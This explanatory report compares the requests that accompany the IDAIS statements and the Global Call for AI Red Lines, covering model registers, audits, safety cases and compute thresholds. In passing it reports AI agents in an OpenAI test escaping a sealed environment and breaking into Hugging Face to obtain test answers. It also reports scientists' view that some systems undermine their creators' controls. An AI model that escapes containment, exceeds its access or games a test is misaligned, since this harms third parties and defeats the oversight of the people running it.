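# What the IDAIS statements and the 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines ask for besides prohibitions

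## What are the IDAIS statements and the Global Call for AI Red Lines?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings at which scientists from China, North America, Europe and elsewhere write joint statements on the dangers of advanced AI. The Global Call for AI Red Lines is a public appeal to governments that three research and policy organisations launched at the United Nations in September 2025. Both deal mainly with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

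The IDAIS statements and the Global Call for AI Red Lines are best known for their red lines, which are prohibitions on AI behaviours or uses that proponents consider unacceptable in all circumstances, such as letting an AI system decide on a nuclear launch. Scientists and campaigners also used these texts to request many other things, including registers of powerful models and a new international body. This report calls every request other than a prohibition an accompanying measure.

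### The dialogues

Four scientists convened the first dialogue in October 2023. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing had both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The other two were Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua. The meetings produce consensus statements, which participants sign in their own names. The statements have no legal force.

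The Safe AI Forum, a small non-profit, runs the series. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded the Forum in 2023 as a project inside FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, which announced the Forum's independence in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). According to IDAIS, the Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs. Philanthropists provide at least part of its funding. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists grants for the dialogues of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reports two recommended grants to the Forum, totalling $1,167,513, for its work on AI policy.

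Some company employees have signed the statements, however. The chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance signed the Beijing statement, and an Anthropic researcher signed the Venice statement.

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Nineteen people signed the statement, which appears in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's research group at Berkeley. The signatories judged that AI might pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades. They already wanted red lines, though they did not say what the lines were. If a system crossed one, they wanted its operators to be required to shut it down immediately, along with every copy.

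That list came from the second dialogue, which the Safe AI Forum held with the Beijing Academy of AI in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, joined the group there. On the second day the scientists took their proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads. FAR.AI's account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), describes the officials as enthusiastic about the statement, but it is the organisers' own report of a private meeting and mentions no promise by any official to act.

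Six months later, from 5 to 8 September 2024, the group met in Venice with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, as co-host. The participants worked on how to enforce the list and added nothing to it, as FAR.AI explained in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The resulting statement covers governance in more detail than the others. Its title, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), reuses a phrase from Ditchley Park. The signatories used the phrase to mean that the risks cross national borders, so states should cooperate on safety even while they compete on AI capabilities. They presented the text to policymakers including Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland.

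The fourth dialogue, in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, focused more narrowly on AI systems that deceive the people who build and supervise them. The Safe AI Forum's partners were the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* places the signing on the sidelines of the World AI Conference, and TMTPost, a Chinese technology news site, reported that Hinton signed alongside more than 20 other experts. By then the scientists believed that some existing systems had shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' controls. They again asked for red lines, this time with compliance that outsiders could verify.

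The London dialogue followed on 17–19 April 2026 at the Royal Society. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative as co-host. The statement, which Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research reprinted in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), concerns cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its signatories expected people outside government with very few resources to gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year. The English text does not contain the words "red line". Everything the scientists requested in London is an accompanying measure, which suggests how far the dialogues had moved from the list of red lines that made them known.

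### The Global Call

Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced the Global Call on 22 September 2025, at the high-level meeting for the UN's 80th anniversary. The three organisers were the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit in Paris; The Future Society, a non-profit that advises governments on AI; and CHAI, which had also been a partner in the first dialogue. Twenty other organisations supported them.

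In their press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the organisers reported more than 200 individuals and 70 organisations as signatories at launch, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. By the summer of 2026 the campaign's website, Global Call for AI Red Lines, reported more than 300 individuals and more than 90 organisations, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. It also reported 15 prize-winners, but that figure combines Nobel and Turing laureates, so it does not show growth from the original ten.

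The Call's signatories are a more varied group than the participants in the dialogues. Bengio, Yao, Russell, Hinton and Zhang all signed, but so did the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the actor Stephen Fry and a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The organisations that signed include press-freedom and children's-rights groups, AI safety institutes and Z.ai, a Chinese developer of large models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign as organisations, although senior people at all three signed as individuals. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins Global Call for International Agreement to Check ‘Unprecedented Dangers’* records that the group's director, Edetaen Ojo, endorsed the Call both personally and for the organisation.

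The core text that these people signed has four paragraphs and asks only that governments reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with the lines in operation and robust means of enforcing them. Below it on the website is a much longer set of frequently asked questions (FAQ), written by the organisers, who caution that the answers may not reflect the view of every signatory. Nearly everything concrete about enforcement is in the FAQ, so it carries the authority of the organisers rather than that of the laureates and former presidents who signed.

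The two texts also differ over the deadline. Read literally, the core text sets a deadline of the end of 2026 for a working agreement. In the FAQ, the organisers describe a slower route in which the year would end with either a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint ministerial statement launching them, and a treaty would come later. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), from September, CeSIA, The Future Society and a third group were still urging governments to open negotiations. Two months later, the UN Secretary-General was asking for safeguards within a year, according to the headline of Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

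### The prohibitions

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Beijing text, contains five red lines. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without a human's explicit approval and help, and building a new system of similar or greater ability counts as copying. No system should act to unduly increase its own power and influence. None should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. None should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross any of the other four lines.

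Enforcing the other rules depends on the rule on deception. Regulators must examine a system to learn whether it can replicate itself or attack a network, and a system that hides its abilities would pass.

The organisers of the Global Call give ten examples in their FAQ. Six concern uses, meaning what people and organisations do with AI:

- handing nuclear launch authority, or critical command-and-control decisions, to an AI system
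- weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and clear human accountability
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- AI systems that let users believe they are dealing with a human being
- generating child sexual abuse material, or drawing minors into hidden or manipulative interactions
- manipulating large populations with systems more persuasive than human experts

The other four concern behaviours, meaning what the systems themselves can do:

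- the uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure through cyberattacks
- deploying systems that help to develop weapons of mass destruction
- developing or deploying systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation
- developing systems that nobody can shut down immediately once humans have lost meaningful control

These are only examples. The organisers write that the campaign does not focus on endorsing any specific red line, and they leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Signatories of the Global Call therefore endorsed the idea of having red lines, whereas those who signed the Beijing statement endorsed five specific prohibitions.

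Both lists cover self-replication, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but their wording differs in ways that would matter in a law. The Beijing rule requires a human both to approve a system's self-improvement and to assist in it, while the Global Call's example requires only authorisation. A system that upgraded itself unaided after an engineer gave permission would therefore break the Beijing rule but not the Call's. Only the Beijing list covers power-seeking and the deception of regulators, but it is limited to catastrophic risks and has no equivalent of the Call's examples on surveillance, impersonation and children.

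Rules of the form "No AI system should" do something also don't specify who must follow them, who must check the system, when and how to check it, or what happens if it fails. More careful drafting of the prohibitions would not fix this. The signatories try to assign these responsibilities through the accompanying measures.

### What a signature commits anyone to

All of these texts are appeals by private persons and organisations. No state is a party to any of them, and signing creates no legal duty for signatories or their employers. Ong Chen Hui, a senior official at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, signed in Venice, but not on behalf of Singapore. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the Global Call without committing OpenAI. Z.ai signed as an organisation, but it endorsed a request to governments and promised nothing about its own models. AGORA, an online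 archive of AI laws and policy documents, files the Beijing and Venice statements as "enacted", so readers there could easily mistake them for law.

The word "commitment" can be misleading in a similar way, because the scientists who signed the statements were asking others to make the commitments. At Ditchley Park they called on leading developers for a minimum spending commitment on safety. In Venice they wanted national safety authorities to commit to a set of emergency preparations, and in London they recommended that states commit to preventing AI-enabled attacks. At the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, by contrast, leading AI companies themselves pledged to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. That pledge was also voluntary, but the companies can keep or break it, whereas the Beijing statement isn't a promise that its signatories could break.

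None of the texts is law, so their value to a government depends on how much usable policy they contain. Three questions help to assess each measure. Is it specific, stating who must do what, above which threshold and by when? Is it meant to be binding, with legal consequences for a breach, or would a voluntary practice satisfy the signatories? Could an official carry it out as written, without first inventing the missing parts?

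In the Global Call's list of prohibitions, under the heading of children's safety, the organisers add that child-facing AI systems should undergo mandatory child-rights impact assessments before deployment and continuous monitoring afterwards. This request is fairly specific about which systems it covers and when the duty applies. The word "mandatory" makes clear that the organisers want a binding rule, but the request appears only in the FAQ, which the signatories did not sign. Officials applying it would still have to decide what the assessment must contain, who reads it, and which findings would keep a product off the market.

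## What does each text ask for besides prohibitions?

The assessments for child-facing systems appear only in the Global Call's FAQ. Most of the other measures come from the dialogues, and some are older than the red lines. The first statement (IDAIS, 2023), issued at Ditchley Park four months before the dialogues listed any prohibitions, called for mandatory registration, third-party audits of advanced models and shutdown procedures for unsafe ones. The signatories also wanted developers and government agencies to spend more on safety and governance research. In the version that CHAI published, the minimum for developers is one third of their AI research budgets. The same text also calls for an international process to coordinate on advanced AI.

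### Beijing

The five prohibitions take up about 130 of the roughly 640 words in the IDAIS statement from Beijing. More than half of the text is a "Roadmap to Red Line Enforcement", divided into governance, measurement and evaluation, and technical collaboration.

On governance, the signatories wanted countries to immediately start registering AI models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. Registration was meant to let governments see the most advanced AI within their borders and stop dangerous models from spreading or operating. National regulators would adopt internationally aligned requirements, and a country could access global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met the common standard. The signatories also wanted to keep the most dangerous technologies from proliferating while giving people broad access to AI's benefits. To do this,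 they proposed multilateral institutions and agreements, with enforcement mechanisms, to govern the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of mental work.

The part on measurement and evaluation covers how to tell whether a system is near a red line. The signatories wanted methods for making the red lines testable before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing one. They also wanted investment in automated testing and in red teaming, where testers try to provoke a system into dangerous behaviour. Developers would bear the burden of showing convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines.

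The proposals for technical collaboration are addressed mainly to scientists and their funders. They call for the international research community to build a stronger network through visiting-researcher programmes, conferences and workshops, and for AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

The Beijing text names only "we" as the party to carry out nearly half of these measures. It uses "we should" for registration, the limits on proliferation, the new institutions, the methods for testing red lines and the investment in red teaming. The professors and company executives who signed it can't set up a national register, so "we" must mean governments there, and probably for the new institutions too. It is less clear who should develop the tests, since governments, companies and the signatories could all do it. The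 sentence on market access doesn't specify who would close a market to a country that failed its audit.

### Venice

The IDAIS statement from Venice, written to enforce the Beijing lines, is about twice as long as the Beijing one and contains no list of prohibitions. The term "red line" occurs three times, all in one paragraph, where the signatories wrote that developers must show national authorities that their systems will not cross lines "such as those defined in the IDAIS-Beijing consensus statement". The Venice statement does not explain what those lines are, but *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, its reprint in Noema magazine, summarizes them in brackets at that point.

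The closest the signatories came to a prohibition of their own was a long-term aim for states to create an international regime that would prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks.

More immediately, the signatories asked states to keep holding AI summits and to give enough resources to AI Safety Institutes, the government-backed bodies that test models and work on standards. Each state would also develop an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks within its jurisdiction. These authorities would write a global contingency plan together. The rest of the statement sets out three "processes" for the international community to consider.

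The first is a set of emergency preparedness agreements and institutions. The domestic authorities would commit to model registration, disclosures, incident reporting, contingency plans and tripwires. A tripwire is a condition agreed in advance that triggers a set response, although the signatories did not define the word. States would also need an international body to bring the authorities together and ensure that each country adopted a minimum set of these measures. Over time, the body could set standards for checking how countries enforced their own rules on developers. States could back those standards with incentives and penalties, such as conditions on market access.

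Most of the duties in the second process, the safety assurance framework, fall on developers. Before deploying a model above a specified capability threshold, a developer would submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The signatories also wanted early-warning thresholds to mark the capability levels at which a model may cross or come close to a red line. For sufficiently advanced systems, the safety case should cover the developer's organisation, including its incentives and lines of accountability.

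The signatories suggested continuing assurance after release through automated assessment of how models behave, central databases of AI incidents, and reports on where AI has become part of critical systems. They also wanted automatic checks that would safely shut down a model if someone ran it in a setting its safety case did not cover.

States have their own duties under the framework:

- They should require developers to test regularly for concerning capabilities.
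- They should provide for independent audits before deployment, with access to a developer's staff, systems and records.
- They could require independent experts to approve a safety case before a developer trains a high-capability model further or deploys it.
- They can help to establish ethical norms for AI engineers, for example a personal duty to protect the public interest like that of doctors and lawyers.
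- They should build the processes needed for adequate monitoring after deployment.
- They should work towards recognising one another's frameworks.

Some of these requests are worded more weakly than others. The signatories wrote that states "should" mandate testing, but only that they "could" require expert approval of safety cases.

The third process is independent research on AI safety and verification. States, philanthropists, corporations and experts would support it through Global AI Safety and Verification Funds. Besides basic safety research, the funds would pay for methods that let a state check a developer's claims without exposing confidential information. States might later use the same methods to check one another's claims.

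### Shanghai and London

The organisers' summary of the Shanghai statement, on the page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists three requests. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the statement, published a shorter summary that lists the same three.

The first request is for safety assurance from developers. The organisers' version specifies mandatory safety evaluations, red teaming, and monitoring before and after deployment. Concordia AI's version does not give these details.

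The second request is for the international community to establish red lines that outsiders can verify. The organisers add that an international body would support the red lines by coordinating standards and verification. This is the only one of the three requests that includes prohibitions, though much of it concerns how to check compliance.

The third request is for research on "safe-by-design" AI, which developers make safe from the outset instead of adding protections later. Concordia AI describes this as a call for investment, but neither summary identifies who would pay.

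Both summaries omit several familiar measures, including model registration, market-access conditions and a fixed share of research spending. This is only weak evidence that the scientists dropped them, because each summary covers the requests in a few lines. Concordia AI also judged that much of the Shanghai text repeated earlier statements.

The London statement of April 2026 is a larger departure. According to Tsinghua IIIS, the signatories called on states to recognise the spread of AI-enabled cyberattack and biological-misuse capabilities as a common threat and to commit to coordinated prevention. Their priorities included protecting critical infrastructure, strengthening safeguards on frontier models and building robust evaluation capacity. They saw events in cybersecurity as a warning about biological risks and losing control of increasingly autonomous systems.

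Most of the measures from Beijing and Venice apply to the companies that build AI or the authorities that supervise them. Protecting critical infrastructure also involves the operators of power grids, hospitals and other likely targets. This protection would help even if every attempt to keep dangerous capabilities out of AI models failed, which may be why it appears in a statement whose signatories expected such capabilities to reach non-state groups within a year. Under the Tsinghua notice, states must commit to prevention, but the notice does not divide the priorities among governments, developers and infrastructure operators.

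### The Global Call's core text and its FAQ

The core text of the Global Call for AI Red Lines has fewer than 200 words, and more than half of them describe dangers. Only the last two paragraphs cover enforcement. The signatories asked for red lines that are "clear and verifiable". They wanted the lines to build on and enforce existing global frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments, so that all providers of advanced AI would be accountable to shared thresholds. They also urged governments to ensure that the lines are operational and have "robust enforcement mechanisms". The core text does not specify a mechanism or name an institution to run one.

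The text is probably so general partly because the campaign wanted a wide range of signatories. In the discussion under the launch announcement, *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, an organiser said the campaign had not centred its message on the risk of human extinction because that would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing, and it wanted the broadest and most influential coalition possible. A detailed plan for licences and inspections would have given potential signatories more reasons to refuse.

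The plan is in the FAQ on the Global Call for AI Red Lines website, where one of ten questions is about who would enforce the red lines. The organisers expect enforcement to combine three levels:

- A binding international treaty would harmonise the rules, so that companies could not escape them by moving to a less strict country.
- National governments would turn the treaty into domestic law and create regulators to license advanced AI systems, carry out mandatory safety audits and impose severe penalties.
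- An impartial international body, modelled on organisations such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, could develop standard audit procedures and verify independently that AI systems comply.

The organisers think that the International Network of AI Safety and Security Institutes is well placed to play a role in this verification.

In another answer, the Global Call campaign writes that any future treaty should rest on three pillars: a list of prohibitions, auditable verification mechanisms, and an independent body, established by the parties, to oversee implementation.

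The FAQ also suggests some preparatory tasks. The UN's Independent Scientific Panel on AI could publish a brief on which red lines are technically clear and verifiable, with technical help from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Governments could turn the voluntary pledges that companies made in Seoul into shared risk thresholds and write these into national regulation and public procurement. Procurement rules would let governments apply the thresholds as customers, without waiting for a treaty.

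The signatures cover only the core text. The signatures of Joseph Stiglitz and Mary Robinson, for example, show that they support "robust enforcement mechanisms" for AI red lines, but are not evidence that they support licensing or an inspectorate modelled on the nuclear agency.

The organisers have also revised the FAQ since the launch. By July 2026 it mentioned a March 2026 report from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi that year. The list of example prohibitions had eight entries around the time of the launch, and the organisers later added children's safety and large-scale persuasion. The request for mandatory child-rights assessments is in the entry on children, so the original signatories could not have seen it in the list when they signed.

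The organisers also revised what the FAQ says about verification. At the launch, they cited the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that rivals can agree on binding rules. A reader of the announcement objected that this treaty had no verification measures and that the Soviet Union had greatly expanded its secret weapons programme after signing it. An organiser replied that the team would see whether it could add a caveat. The revised FAQ still cites the convention without a caveat, but adds that the Chemical Weapons Convention "went further" by creating a verification body. The sentence on the three treaty pillars has not changed.

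### Changes from one text to the next

Each cell in the table names the party that would have to act, and "we" is the signatories' own word. A dash means the measure is absent. For Shanghai and London, it means only that the measure is absent from the summaries by the organisers, Concordia AI and Tsinghua IIIS.

| Measure | Beijing, 2024 | Venice, 2024 | Shanghai, 2025 | London, 2026 | Global Call core text, 2025 | Global Call FAQ, as of July 2026 |
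|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model registration | "We" | Domestic authorities | – | – | – | – |
| Incident reporting and contingency plans | – | Experts and domestic authorities | – | – | – | – |
| Tripwires | – | Domestic authorities | – | – | – | – |
| Early-warning thresholds | – | "We" | – | – | – | – |
| Testing and evaluation | "We" | Developers, under state mandate | Developers | No party named | – | Child-facing systems only; no party named |
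| Evidence of safety from developers | Developers | Developers, in a safety case | Developers | – | – | – |
| Monitoring after deployment | – | Developers and states | Developers | – | – | Child-facing systems only; no party named |
| Audits of developers | – | States to provide for them, third parties to conduct them | – | – | – | National governments |
| Licences or prior approval | – | States, as an option | – | – | – | National governments |
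| Penalties or other enforcement | No party named (market access) | States (market access and other means) | – | – | Governments, means unspecified | National governments |
| International body | "We" | States | International community | – | – | Parties to a treaty |
| Verification of compliance | International audit of national rules | States and an international body | International body | – | Governments, method unspecified | International body |
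| Funding for safety research | Developers and government funders | States, philanthropists, corporations and experts | No party named | – | – | – |
| Limits on proliferation, with shared benefits | "We" | – | – | – | – | – |
| Stronger safeguards on frontier models | – | – | – | No party named | – | – |
| Protection of critical infrastructure | – | – | – | No party named | – | – |

The Venice statement makes the largest additions. It calls for incident reporting, contingency plans, tripwires and early-warning thresholds, none of which appear in the Beijing roadmap. It also asks more of developers. The Beijing statement asks them to demonstrate that their systems will not cross the red lines, but does not specify to whom. Under the Venice statement, they must satisfy a domestic authority, allow outside auditors in and keep monitoring the system after deployment.

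What would be audited also changed from one statement to the next. The Ditchley Park statement calls for third-party audits of advanced models. The Beijing statement mentions only international audits of each country's regulations. The Venice statement calls for both kinds, with outside auditors checking developers' claims and the new international body helping countries audit safety regulations.

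Other demands became weaker. In Beijing, the signatories wrote that market access "should" depend on meeting global standards. In Venice, this became one example of how states "can" enforce the standards at some later stage. The call for registration dropped the word "immediately" and no longer mentioned thresholds for deciding which models to register. The spending target changed from "at least one third" of each developer's and government funder's AI research budget to funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of global AI research and development spending. The new version pools money from more kinds of donor but no longer sets a minimum for any individual company or government.

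The Venice statement also omits the Beijing statement's request to limit proliferation while sharing the benefits of AI, and it includes nothing to replace the promise of shared benefits. This could matter in negotiations, since a country without a frontier AI industry may want something in return for adopting rules that others wrote.

The FAQ's plan is tougher than the Venice statement in some respects. The Venice statement made expert approval of safety cases optional and applied it only to models above the early-warning thresholds, whereas the FAQ would have national regulators license advanced systems. The plan also replaces market-access conditions with severe penalties, which the organisers do not specify. But it has no register of models, no incident reporting and no research fund, so a regulator following it could punish violations but would have few of the tools that the Venice signatories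 proposed for finding them. The organisers cite the Beijing statement's red lines in the FAQ as evidence of scientific consensus, but they do not mention the roadmap that fills more than half of that statement.

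## What would governments have to be told about models and incidents?

The IDAIS statements from Beijing and Venice propose model registration and incident reporting. With registration, governments would know which models exist before anything goes wrong, so they could apply rules to them. Incident reports would let them learn from accidents that developers might otherwise keep quiet.

### Registration in the Beijing statement

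The IDAIS statement from Beijing has two sentences on registration. The first covers models and training runs above a compute or capability threshold. A training run is the computation, often lasting months, that produces a model. A compute threshold is a cut-off in the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and a capability threshold would be a level of skill, for example at finding flaws in software.

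The second sentence gives two purposes, visibility and "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". A list of models is enough for visibility, but the levers require legal powers attached to that list, such as a power to suspend a model's registration together with a ban on hosting unregistered models. Timing also matters more for the levers. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall the copies. A government that wanted to stop distribution would have to know about the model before release, which is a good reason to register training runs as well as finished models.

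The Venice statement's one addition on registration is that states might in future make "declarations of significant training runs" that other states could verify. Governments would then report to one another, whereas under the Beijing proposal a developer reports to its own government.

### What a working register needs

An official setting up a register from either text would first have to choose the threshold. Capability thresholds suit finished models, but a rule for training runs has to use compute or something else the developer knows in advance, because nobody can test the capabilities of a model that doesn't exist yet.

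The official would also have to decide whether developers must file before training, during it, when it ends or at release. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. Some of the agents ran on a powerful model that OpenAI had not released. If developers had to file only at release, the register would have had no entry for that model.

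Neither text specifies what a registry entry should contain. The Venice statement lists "disclosures" next to registration but doesn't say what developers would disclose. To keep track of models, a government would probably want the developer's name, the compute used, the intended uses and any test results. To intervene quickly, it would also need to know which data centres hold the weights and whom to contact at any hour.

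Details like these would make the register valuable to thieves and foreign intelligence services, so governments would also have to decide who can read it. A public register would let outside researchers notice a missing model, but developers would put less in it. Officials could publish a short entry and keep the sensitive details confidential, but they would then need rules on which other agencies and governments may read those details.

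Finally, the authority needs to know whether it may only file the entries it reads or may also ask questions, order tests or halt the training run. The Beijing text mentions "levers" but doesn't specify what they are.

### A worked example of a compute threshold

Engineers estimate the compute used to train a language model with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

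Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The result is in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. For each token, making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

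A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, is a real model of almost exactly this size. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's frontier AI law sets one of 10²⁶ FLOP. The example uses more than three times the European threshold but only 36% of the Californian one. A model with the same number of parameters would cross the European threshold after about 4.2 trillion training tokens and the Californian one after about 42 trillion.

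The formula does not fully specify which compute to count. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. If the developer in the example spent another 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on improving the model, it would reach the Californian threshold without training a new model from scratch.

Many recent models also use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the parameters in use, well below the European threshold, and 6.0 × 10²⁵ for all of them, well above it. The lower figure is correct because the threshold applies to operations the computer performs.

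### Is compute a good measure of danger?

The main weakness of compute thresholds is that, as training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. By the formula, DeepSeek-V3 took less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, yet DeepSeek reported that its model did better on most benchmarks. California's legislators acknowledged this problem in SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that new legislation might then be necessary.

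Compute is also a poor guide to what a model is for. A small model trained on genetic sequences could be more useful to someone designing a pathogen than a much larger model that writes advertisements. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with this by setting two thresholds for reporting to the US government, 10²⁶ operations in general and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order covered training runs, so it was close to what the Beijing signatories wanted a few months later. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

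How a developer runs a model matters too, and training compute doesn't measure that. For the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block high-risk cyber activity.

The case for compute is mainly practical. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition covers them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can check it. Compute does well on all three criteria. A developer has to plan for the chips in advance, and the data centre's operator has its own record of how they were used. Capability tests come later and depend on the tester's skill, and a model may score below its actual ability.

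Large training runs are also so expensive that few companies would have to report. If a threshold covers a harmless model, the developer only has to fill in an unnecessary form. Missing a dangerous model is much worse, so a register based on compute should have a low threshold and some way to add models below it. Compute would then determine who has to report, with tests used to identify the dangerous models. That seems reasonable, and the Beijing wording allows it, since the signatories mentioned both kinds of threshold.

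### Registration duties now in force

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the Beijing request. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model meeting the 10²⁵ threshold, or of learning that it will, so the duty can arise during training. The provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate models as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including their capabilities and number of users, and it must publish a list of all models in this class. The notification duty has applied since August 2025, and in August 2026 the Commission gained powers to enforce it, including by restricting a model's access to the European market.

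The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A company could therefore argue that it need not notify the European Commission of a model it uses only for its own research, however large.

SB 53 sets a compute threshold but doesn't create a register of models. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a model. The report must give the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use, as well as the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. It doesn't have to state how much compute the developer used, even though the law applies only above the compute threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their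 assessments of catastrophic risk, which broadly means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

These larger developers must also tell the state about models they have not released. They send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal for the summaries. California therefore learns only about risks that a company has chosen to assess. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have an incentive to assess less if a duty to report depends on a risk assessment for which the law sets no minimum.

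It is also uncertain how well companies comply. At a hearing in August 2026, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local (2026). The next month the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publish, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

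SB 53 also gives the state no power to halt a model. An earlier bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, would have required companies to maintain a kill switch and have annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November his office announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

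China's filing system is the oldest of the three and serves a different purpose. Rules from 2022 require providers of certain recommendation algorithms to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launch. They must state the type of algorithm and its field of use, and submit a self-assessment. Rules from 2023 extended the filing duty to generative AI services and added a security assessment. In practice, providers of these services complete the process before opening them to the public, so regulators can keep a service off the market.

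The duty, however, applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. A modest chatbot can meet that test, while the 2023 rules exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train the country's largest model without filing anything under these rules until it launched a service.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | China's filing rules |
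|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | Training compute of 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP | A public service able to influence opinion or mobilise people |
| When the developer must act | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will | By release, with periodic summaries on internal use from large developers | Within ten working days of launch; before launch, in practice, for generative AI |
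| Who receives the information | European Commission | The public, and the Office of Emergency Services for internal use | Cyberspace Administration of China |
| Does it cover training runs? | Yes, for models meant for the EU market | No | No |
| Can the authority stop a model? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does the 3.6 × 10²⁵ model count? | Yes | No | Only if it powers such a service |

None of these rules fully meets the Beijing request. The EU rule has the right kind of threshold, an early deadline and a means of enforcement, but it covers models that enter the EU market, whereas the signatories wanted each government to see the most advanced AI within its own borders. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China. California, where several of them are headquartered, relies on published reports, and China's filings don't single out the most powerful models.

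### Disclosures, incident reports and contingency plans in Venice

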